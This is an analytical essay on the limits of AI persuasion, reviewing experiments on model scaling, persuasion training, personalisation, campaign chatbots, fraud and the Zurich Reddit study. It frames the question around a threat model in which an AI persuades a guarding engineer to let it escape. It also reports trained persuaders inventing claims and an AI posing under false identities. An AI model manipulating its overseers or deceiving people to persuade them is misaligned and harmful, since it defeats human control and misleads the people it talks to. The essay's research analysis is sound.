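All of these results concern either donations of at most £1 or opinions that people could change without personal consequences. A target who decides that Britain should return the Parthenon Marbles, for example, doesn't lose a job, break a promise or have to explain the decision to anyone. No one in the experiments tried to persuade a target to give away a password, disobey an employer, hurt somebody or ruin their own life, and ethics committees would have refused to allow some of these requests.

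Unlike the targets, the engineer guarding a sealed computer has agreed in advance to refuse, her job depends on refusing, and she believes that giving in could be disastrous. She also knows that she is talking to an AI with reasons to deceive her. The conspiracy experiments suggest that knowing it's an AI isn't much protection, since those participants knew and still changed their minds. But they had no particular reason to think the AI was working against them, and being wrong about a conspiracy theory would have had few consequences for them.

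Researchers could ethically get closer to her situation by, for example, paying participants £50 to keep a harmless secret for an hour, telling them that an AI will try to get it out of them, and taking the money away if it succeeds. They could raise the payment to see whether the AI's lead over humans persists as refusing becomes more important. If the lead vanished at £50, that would be good evidence for a limit, at least with today's models.

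### Which claims the results affect

The comparative half of the weak claim is now well supported in one setting. In typed conversations between strangers, about policies and small gifts to charity, AI is more persuasive than well-prepared and well-paid experts. With four experiments, ten issues and several kinds of expert, this is unlikely to be a fluke. The other half, that AI's power stays limited, fits the results but doesn't follow from them. More than half of the people who opposed the AI's position didn't adopt it, but a much more capable system might have persuaded them.

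The low-ceiling view, that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion, looks less plausible than it did in 2025. Its supporters wouldn't have expected the AI's effect to be about 55% larger than the elite debaters'. They can still reasonably reply that the AI did no better than coached debaters when it had to write at their speed, so its advantage may come from telling people more. That would help explain the advantage, but an AI trying to get something from the engineer will be able to write at full speed.

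Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific prediction, about getting people to act against their own interests, has not yet failed. Giving slightly more of a £1 bonus to a children's charity hardly counts as acting against one's own interests.

The results are little evidence for or against the strong claim. They concern today's models, not a superintelligence, and requests that people had little reason to refuse. The AI's advantage also came from saying more, which doesn't suggest that there is a way to bypass people's judgment. A supporter of the strong claim could argue that a system with far more to say would persuade people much more, but that depends on whether the effect keeps growing as claims are added.

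Today's AI falls well short of persuading almost everyone, even when agreeing requires no sacrifice, since 52% of opponents didn't end up supporting such a statement. It is still unknown whether AI could persuade a few people to do almost anything, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to do something drastic.

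## Whether persuasion keeps growing with capability and knowledge of the target

An AI that moves opinions by about 13 points in a 14-minute conversation can't control anyone, but a more capable AI might come closer. If the weak claim is right, gains from better models should level off well before an AI can get nearly anyone to do nearly anything. The strong claim is right only if those gains continue very far, or if a future AI has a method of persuasion that today's models don't have.

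### Larger models and single messages

The evidence for levelling off is clearest for single written messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 language models wrote 720 messages about ten American policy issues. Some of the 25,982 participants read one of these messages before giving their opinion. A model of average size for the study, with about 38 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), moved readers' opinions by 5.8 points.

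Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in parameters added only about 2.9 points. If that trend held, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 5.8 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A curve that flattens more sharply implies a gain of only 1.25 points. That curve fit the results better, but only modestly, so the experiment is better evidence that growth is slow than that it is about to stop.

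The researchers also looked at why larger models were more persuasive. Message length, moral language and emotional language didn't predict persuasiveness, but writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side did. The best models already had perfect scores on this, so they can't gain any more from it.

None of these models were specially trained to persuade, though. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling at about 12 points but acknowledged that it could be higher for models trained to persuade. A single message also can't answer the reader's objections.

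### Training and prompting in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested the effects of conversation and special training. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The table gives the study's estimates of what else increased persuasion.

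| Change | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

More computing power reliably makes models more persuasive only when they have had the same post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Among commercial models, which differ in their post-training, the study found no clear relationship between size and persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the older GPT-4o, which is about the same size, by more than the study's curve predicts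 for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

To train models specifically for persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but commercial models gained much less from the reward model, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter. So far, this method has done more to help people with little money build a persuasive AI than to make the best AI more persuasive.

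Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. An AI told to provide facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that sound more manipulative did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

The gains came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have caused the gains. Accuracy probably fell because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of ones it can support.

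Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. In the later experiments against expert humans, which included several newer models, the average effect was about 13 points. The two studies used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that persuasiveness rose sharply as models improved.

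### Training that rewards persuasion

Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for changing the beliefs of a juror played by another language model. Each small model played the prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. The juror model reported how likely it was to convict.

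Before training, one of the models moved a stubborn juror from 10% to 59% on average, and after 100 training steps it moved the juror to 96%. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when tested as estate agents and nutritionists, roles they hadn't been trained for. Penalties for dishonest tactics, combined with guidance and examples of honest persuasion, gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty.

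A rise to 96% seems to fit the strong claim, but a simulated juror is a poor stand-in for a person. It has nothing at stake, such as a job, and its stubbornness is set by a starting number and some instructions. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared human targets with language models playing targets and found that ordinary simulations didn't reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. A persuader trained only against such simulations may learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't have.

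Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to make simulated targets more realistic by giving each one a hidden reason for resisting, such as a belief tied to its identity or a dislike of pressure. A small model trained in this setting got full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model. Training mainly reduced the number of conversations that ended without a decision. The rate of outright refusals was about the same for every system tested, between 4% and 11%. If people respond similarly, such training would help an AI far more with people who are undecided than with people who have firmly decided to say no.

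Experiments with human targets have had mixed results. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested texts from versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 835 people. They had first trained the model on conspiracy material, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then increased its persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing.

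In the study of 76,977 people, by contrast, training models to imitate successful conversations barely increased their persuasiveness, while using a reward model to choose their replies did increase it. Dalmiere and colleagues also found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, although other experiments have often found that it persuades people. Researchers therefore don't yet know which kind of training makes models most persuasive to people, or how persuasive it could make them.

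### How far more claims could take an AI

If AI beat the experts mainly by making more claims, it is worth calculating how far this could take a faster AI. Slowing the AI from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12 made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Going from 12 to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain per doubling was:

4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

At that rate, another 40 points would take about 15 doublings, or roughly 1.2 million claims. People in the experiment read 37 claims in about 14 minutes. At the same pace, reading 1.2 million would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

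This arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling adds the same amount, and it is not a forecast. If every *claim* added the same amount instead, each would add about 0.17 points. Another 40 points would then take about 240 more claims, which would fit into a conversation of under two hours.

Persuasion can't keep rising linearly with the number of claims, because the opinion scale stops at 100. Later claims may also persuade less than earlier ones. In the 2025 study, where most conversations contained far fewer claims, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, rather than 0.17. But other differences between the studies could explain this, and researchers haven't tested conversations with hundreds of claims. Such a test would be inexpensive and would show whether the gain per claim stays roughly constant or shrinks.

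Both calculations also attribute the whole 4.2 points to the number of claims, although slowing the AI made its messages shorter and later too. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but they couldn't tell why. Each claim might add a little, the sheer number of claims might make a case look strong, or more claims might make it likelier that one of them convinces that particular person.

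The third possibility matters most for the strong claim, because knowledge of the target could then replace making many arguments. Suppose only 1 argument in 50 would move a given person, and the AI picks arguments at random. If it makes 37 arguments, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98³⁷, or about 53%. If it knew which argument would work, it could make only that one.

The limit on how much people can read restricts persuasion by piling up claims, but not persuasion in general. The politician's AI adviser gained influence through its record of being right and its control over what she read, and neither depends on how many claims it makes in an hour. The strong claim could still be true if one of these mechanisms, or an undiscovered one, keeps working after additional facts stop helping.

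### What a few personal facts add

If knowing the target can replace quantity, personal information should make an AI more persuasive. The best-known evidence for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which GPT-4 beat human debaters more often than not when it had some demographic facts about its opponent. But measuring the value of those facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them.

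The original paper reported a significant difference between persuasion with and without personal data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant. Personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The data may therefore have had no effect, or may have more than doubled the odds.

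Other experiments have mostly found small benefits from tailoring, or none. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit on immigration or schools either. Its experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, but the messages moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points in total, so tailoring could have increased the effect by a quarter without being detected.

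The study of 76,977 people was large enough to detect smaller effects. It tested three kinds of personalisation, which together added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The benefit is probably real but very small.

Bad personalisation can also make an appeal less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic appeals in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An AI that guesses wrongly about someone might therefore be less persuasive than if it had used a generic appeal.

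### What months of conversation could add

These experiments are a poor test of the strong claim, whose supporters imagine an AI that understands the engineer far better than she understands it. Her age, education and party reveal little about why she would refuse to connect a cable. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) denied that their result showed personalisation doesn't work. They had tested one model with one way of using demographic facts, and expected future experiments to find larger benefits.

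Experiments on conversation also compare an AI given information about the participant in advance with one that starts without it but can learn as they talk. If a participant says she opposes a tax because her brother owns a small shop, the generic AI can respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much advance information adds to what people reveal in conversation, not the full value of knowing someone.

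An AI that had worked with the engineer for six months would have much more information about her, possibly including which colleagues she trusts, which rules she bends when she is tired, and which arguments have changed her mind before. Ordinary products can already collect information like this. *Tailored to you* (2026) points out that assistants can use their memory of earlier chats, details users enter about themselves, and data from other apps.

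Researchers could measure how much knowing a person helps an AI persuade them by recruiting people who had used an assistant for months and agreed to share their history. Before arguing with each participant, the AI would see that person's history, a stranger's, or none. If participants' own history added 10 points where demographic facts add less than one, the existing experiments would be very misleading. If it added only one or two, supporters of the strong claim would need to explain why an even better model of the person would make a large difference.

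Long acquaintance could also make people trust the AI more, but more trust may not change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the personality and emotional language of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot but did not consistently change how much they gave.

Knowing the target helps the AI only if there are words that would persuade her. If no conversation would get the engineer to connect the machine, a perfect model of her would only let the AI find that out sooner. The strong claim requires that such words exist for nearly everyone, and experiments on personalisation can't show whether they do.

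### How developers treat the risk

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks they test for. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework, saying it would instead address persuasion through measures such as rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures make sense if AI is a somewhat better campaigner that people might misuse, but they are much less suited to an AI that is trying to persuade OpenAI's own staff, since it wouldn't be bound by the company's terms of use.

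Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the threshold.

Google DeepMind's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's old "critical" level, which was close to the strong claim. An AI could cross DeepMind's threshold even if only the weak claim is true, by changing the behaviour of a modest share of a very large number of people. This makes the threshold better at warning of dangers that don't depend on mind-hacking. But because it focuses on misuse, a company that relied on it alone could miss a model that is no threat to the public but is very good at persuading its overseers.

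Testing a model only as released could also give false reassurance. The small Llama model became about 50% more persuasive with a reward model, and anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it further. Developers who release a model's parameters should therefore test a version they have trained to persuade.

The training data deserves protection too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the contest with experts, doesn't allow its researchers to share full sets of transcripts with outsiders. One reason is that a record of which conversations changed people's minds, and by how much, is what someone would need to train a more persuasive AI.

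## Whether the laboratory advantage appears in the world

Anyone can rent the kind of model that beat the champion debaters, and an hour of its conversation costs far less than an hour of a canvasser's time. If its persuasive skill works outside experiments, campaigns should be winning over large numbers of voters and fraudsters should be getting rich. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for such effects in politics and on social media and found almost none. He excluded fraud and AI that controls what people see because he wanted to check the skill that the experiments measure, which is persuading people by giving them information and opinions directly.

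### Campaigns and propagandists

Tadepalli starts with the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, but acknowledged that the adverts weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. He argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

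This is weaker evidence than it looks. Polls already count anyone an advert persuaded before the interview. They can also be off by four points for many reasons, so the error could easily hide a one-point AI effect. And the AI that beat the experts did so in conversation, where it could answer objections, which an advert made with AI cannot do.

Campaign chatbots are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts inviting voters to chat with an AI. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with it. Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, reports over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2%.

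One of the firm's partners says 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes this figure to the campaign that reported the 1.7%. The firm benefits from impressive numbers, but if this one is right, a few voters are talking to a chatbot for about four times as long as the typical conversation in the contest with experts.

Foreign propagandists seem to have done even worse. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Tadepalli says many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, when AI was at best about as persuasive as people.

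In Tadepalli's last and more recent example, a campaign group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind. He is probably right, but his only evidence is his impression of such posts.

### Forethought's lower estimate

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, tries to say how persuasive AI is overall. The assessment uses four rough tiers:

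- the median human
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaning meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways

Linch's best guess is that AI is currently more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional. The experiments suggest that it ranks higher, but Linch considers their set-ups contrived and gives more weight to an overall impression that AI has had little effect on the world, with some notable exceptions.

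The donation experiment illustrates the problem with the set-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. Linch replies that this substantially overstates the result because the canvassers asked only for fractions of a pound.

The low estimate conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to, because Linch's definition of persuasion is much broader than what the experiments tested. It includes building relationships, capturing attention, and inventing new ideologies or religions. An AI could argue about pensions better than any human and still be mediocre at most of these.

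A general impression of AI's effects also reflects both how persuasive AI is and how often it gets a chance to persuade people. So Linch's estimate is a reasonable guess about how much influence AI has now, but a poor guide to how much it could have if people listened to it.

### Voters who agreed to listen

Experiments on real elections are closer to real-world persuasion than arguments about the Parthenon Marbles. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations of three to five rounds before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. It also tested them on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

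In the American presidential experiment, 2,306 citizens talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, usually for about six minutes. According to CBS News, policy conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland reached 10 points.

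Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that about 1 in 25 participants in the United States and about 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote. He added that intentions aren't the same as votes. About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later.

The American shift is small compared with the 13-point shift that AI achieved on British policy questions. The comparison is rough because the American study used older models, but most Americans had also firmly made up their minds about Trump, and the weak claim predicts that AI will move such people less.

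Even so, these effects are larger than the nearly zero effects of human campaign contact late in general elections. One reason may be timing, since a third of 4 points is only about 1.3 points, which most studies of real campaigns would struggle to detect. Another is that the researchers recruited people through websites that pay for small online tasks, so participants had a reason to stay and read. Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them. It isn't clear whether the results would carry over to ordinary politics.

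### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paid volunteers by experimenting on people who did not know they were in a study. They had AI-controlled accounts post comments on r/changemyview, where users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their opinion. The researchers reported that their AI earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters did. Linch reports that it reached the 98th percentile of real users.

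The study was a serious breach of research ethics. Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The AI also posed, in different comments, as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after a public outcry, so the results never went through peer review.

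Linch thinks the dishonesty makes the study more realistic, since anyone using AI for a takeover or a fraud would lie too. OpenAI had tested the same model, GPT-4o, by asking contractors to rate its arguments against those of forum users, and their ratings placed it at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what a model can do. But the two percentiles measure different things, because the contractors judged how good an argument looked, while on the forum the person who held the opinion decided whether it had changed.

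This study is the clearest exception to Tadepalli's finding that AI persuasion doesn't work outside the laboratory. But people who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to argue with them and have promised to read the replies. Most commenters there are also casual, so beating 98% of them doesn't mean beating a professional. And a delta can mean that someone conceded a single point. The study therefore suggests that AI remains persuasive outside the laboratory when people want to hear an argument, but it gives little indication of whether AI can persuade people who don't.

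### Fraud

Fraudsters have a strong motive to use persuasive AI, and no ethics committee restricts them. In a Harvard Kennedy School study of 101 people, described in Frank on Fraud's *Artificial Intelligence Achieves 54% Success Rate in Email Scams* (2025), 54% of recipients clicked a link in scam emails written by AI. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary mass-produced ones. With so few people spread over several kinds of email, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between AI and human experts. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than handing over money.

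In a larger study of phone scams, reported in Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026), 4,100 American adults judged recordings of calls made by six commercial voice systems and by humans. Across five scams, about 16.5% of participants said yes or maybe to going along with the caller. When the call used a cloned voice and came from a supposed relative in trouble, up to 36.1% said yes or maybe, but only 6.5% said yes.

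Participants identified 70.3% of the synthetic voices as machines, but they also called roughly two thirds of the human callers machines, because they had mostly become suspicious of everyone. Sounding human didn't make a caller more successful once the researchers accounted for other qualities, while each step up in rated persuasiveness multiplied the odds of compliance by 2.58. The persuasiveness result is partly circular, because people who feel inclined to comply will probably rate the caller as persuasive.

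The figures could be too high or too low. Participants listened to recordings of someone else's call, in the cloned voice of a researcher they didn't know, which is very different from picking up the phone and hearing your own daughter crying. The team had also edited out the moments when the AI refused or added disclaimers.

AI may matter to fraudsters mainly because it is cheap. The researchers calculated that scam calls lose money when made by humans earning $34.55 an hour, the American wage they assumed, but make a few dollars an hour in profit when made by AI. But Help Net Security points out that scam operations in Southeast Asia have paid workers far less and run at scale for years. A fraudster who replaces those workers with AI could call many more people without being any better at persuading each one.

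### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli's main explanation for the gap is that people in experiments have agreed to give their attention, whereas a real canvasser has to keep them from closing the door. Simon, who considers attention harder to get than agreement, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful but much smaller than the price of AI conversation alone would suggest.

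By Parsi's figures, the campaign sent 23,000 texts and 400 people chatted. If 1 in 25 of them had changed their vote, as in the American experiment, the campaign would have gained 16 votes, or about 1 for every 1,400 texts. That is fewer votes per contact than even Kalla and Broockman's estimate for human campaigns, although a text costs much less than a visit. An AI could be superb at conversation and still gain a candidate few votes if so few people chat with it.

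This explanation is compatible with the weak claim. It mainly counts against predictions that campaigns will use AI to transform public opinion, and even there it doesn't cover chatbots that people already use. A company that wanted its own chatbot to persuade its users wouldn't have to seek them out, because they open it themselves, ask it for advice and read what it writes.

Whether the target can leave matters for the strong claim. An AI has to persuade people to stay in the conversation, so one that loses 98% of them at the first message is far from able to persuade "almost anyone". But the engineer and the politician with an AI adviser already read what the AI writes, so it doesn't have to persuade them to pay attention.

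### Little of the right kind of use

Perhaps the technology works but hardly anyone has used it properly. Campaigns spent the most on adverts, and Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting with chatbots.

The chatbots also lacked much of what had made AI persuasive in the laboratory. Some could discuss only material that the campaign had supplied, and their replies often came after a delay. Vector, for example, has a second AI check each answer before sending it. These precautions are sensible, but they may remove the AI's main advantage, since its lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers made it slow down and write less.

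Most users also have not trained an AI on their own results. One forum commenter expects that a company that trained a model on many real customers, perhaps to sell products for commission, would produce a far more persuasive one than any hobbyist could.

If this explanation is right, results should improve as campaigns learn. At the price Simon cites, spending $187 million on conversations instead of adverts would persuade between 2.5 and 3.9 million voters. Costs would probably rise after the most willing voters had replied, but even half that effect should be visible in a national election. If campaigns spend that much in 2028 and careful studies find no effect, it will be hard to keep blaming a lack of use. The weak claim would then look much less relevant to politics. The strong claim would be largely unaffected, because a lack of customers is not evidence of how far a superintelligence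 could move one person.

### Effects that nobody would notice

AI persuasion might also be working without being noticed. Fraud victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote the messages that fooled them, and the Reddit users didn't realise they were arguing with AI until the forum's moderators told them. Olejnik, a researcher who studies online propaganda, believes the best way to find AI influence operations is to look for coordination between whole conversations. As far as he knows, no government agency or company does this.

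Opponents can hide the effect of persuasion by countering it. One forum writer opened a play-money betting market on whether anyone could persuade him to settle it as "yes", after promising to try hard to settle it as "no". He gave in after a month, partly because people had pledged about $4,000 to charity. He noticed that each side pushed harder when the other did. A commenter replied that peer pressure has the opposite effect, because people join in as the urging gets louder. But in an election, a party that sees its rival gaining usually campaigns harder, so the final vote can understate what each side's persuasion achieved.

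But noise and opposition can conceal a shift of one point, not one of 40. This explanation helps defend the weak claim, which is compatible with small effects on the public, but it gives little support to the view that today's AI already comes close to mind-hacking. If someone had a tool that could change most voters' minds or empty most bank accounts, we would probably have noticed.

### A narrower skill

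The remaining possibility is that AI is very good at a skill only loosely connected with influence. The experiments mostly measured how far AI could move a stranger's opinion in one typed conversation, with nothing at stake. A fundraiser, for example, also has to choose whom to approach, win their trust and ask at the right moment.

AI's advantage in experiments also comes partly from how people currently treat AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone argued with an AI about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its view. They tended to think that an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. An AI posing as a human on social media would lose this advantage.

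People might also become more guarded. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), about 3,200 Americans in two studies talked to an AI that tried to change their attitudes or beliefs. A short warning beforehand reduced the AI's effect by about 46% (confidence interval 33% to 58%). If a warning reduced the AI's 12.9-point effect in the contest with experts by the same proportion, about 7 points would remain, slightly less than the elite debaters achieved with people who had not been warned. But the warning's effect might wear off, and people might become warier of human persuaders too.

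If AI's skill is this narrow, the comparative half of the weak claim is true when AI argues by text with a stranger who isn't on guard, but it is unproven elsewhere. This would weaken the strong claim more, because that claim has to cover people who know the AI is trying to manipulate them, like the engineer, who has already been warned.

Low reply rates make lack of attention the best-supported explanation for campaign chatbots' poor results, and campaigns' precautions probably worsen those results. The Reddit study suggests that AI can be persuasive outside laboratories, but neither it nor the fraud studies show AI outdoing skilled professionals at getting people to do something costly. A campaign could distinguish lack of attention from lack of skill by randomly assigning everyone who replies to its texts to either an AI or an experienced volunteer, then surveying both groups a month later.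 If the AI did no better than the volunteers with people who were already paying attention, lack of attention couldn't fully explain the chatbots' poor results.

### Why this is limited evidence about a superintelligence

Today's AI isn't a superintelligence, so believers in the strong claim needn't expect current systems to have much effect. Suppose someone gives the strong claim a 30% chance, and thinks the chance of seeing only small effects in 2026 is 90% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. Seeing only small effects should then lower their estimate from 30% to about 29%.

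The update should be larger for anyone who expected superhuman persuasion to arrive early. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Someone who shares that view might think there was only a 60% chance of seeing such small effects by now if the strong claim is true. Their estimate of the probability that the claim is true should then fall from 30% to about 21%.

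Elections and social media would also reveal little about the kinds of persuasion that matter most to the catastrophe arguments. An AI trying to escape would need to persuade only one engineer to connect a cable, or a few officials to trust its advice. Either could happen without affecting the polls, and the AI would have no reason to practise on voters first.
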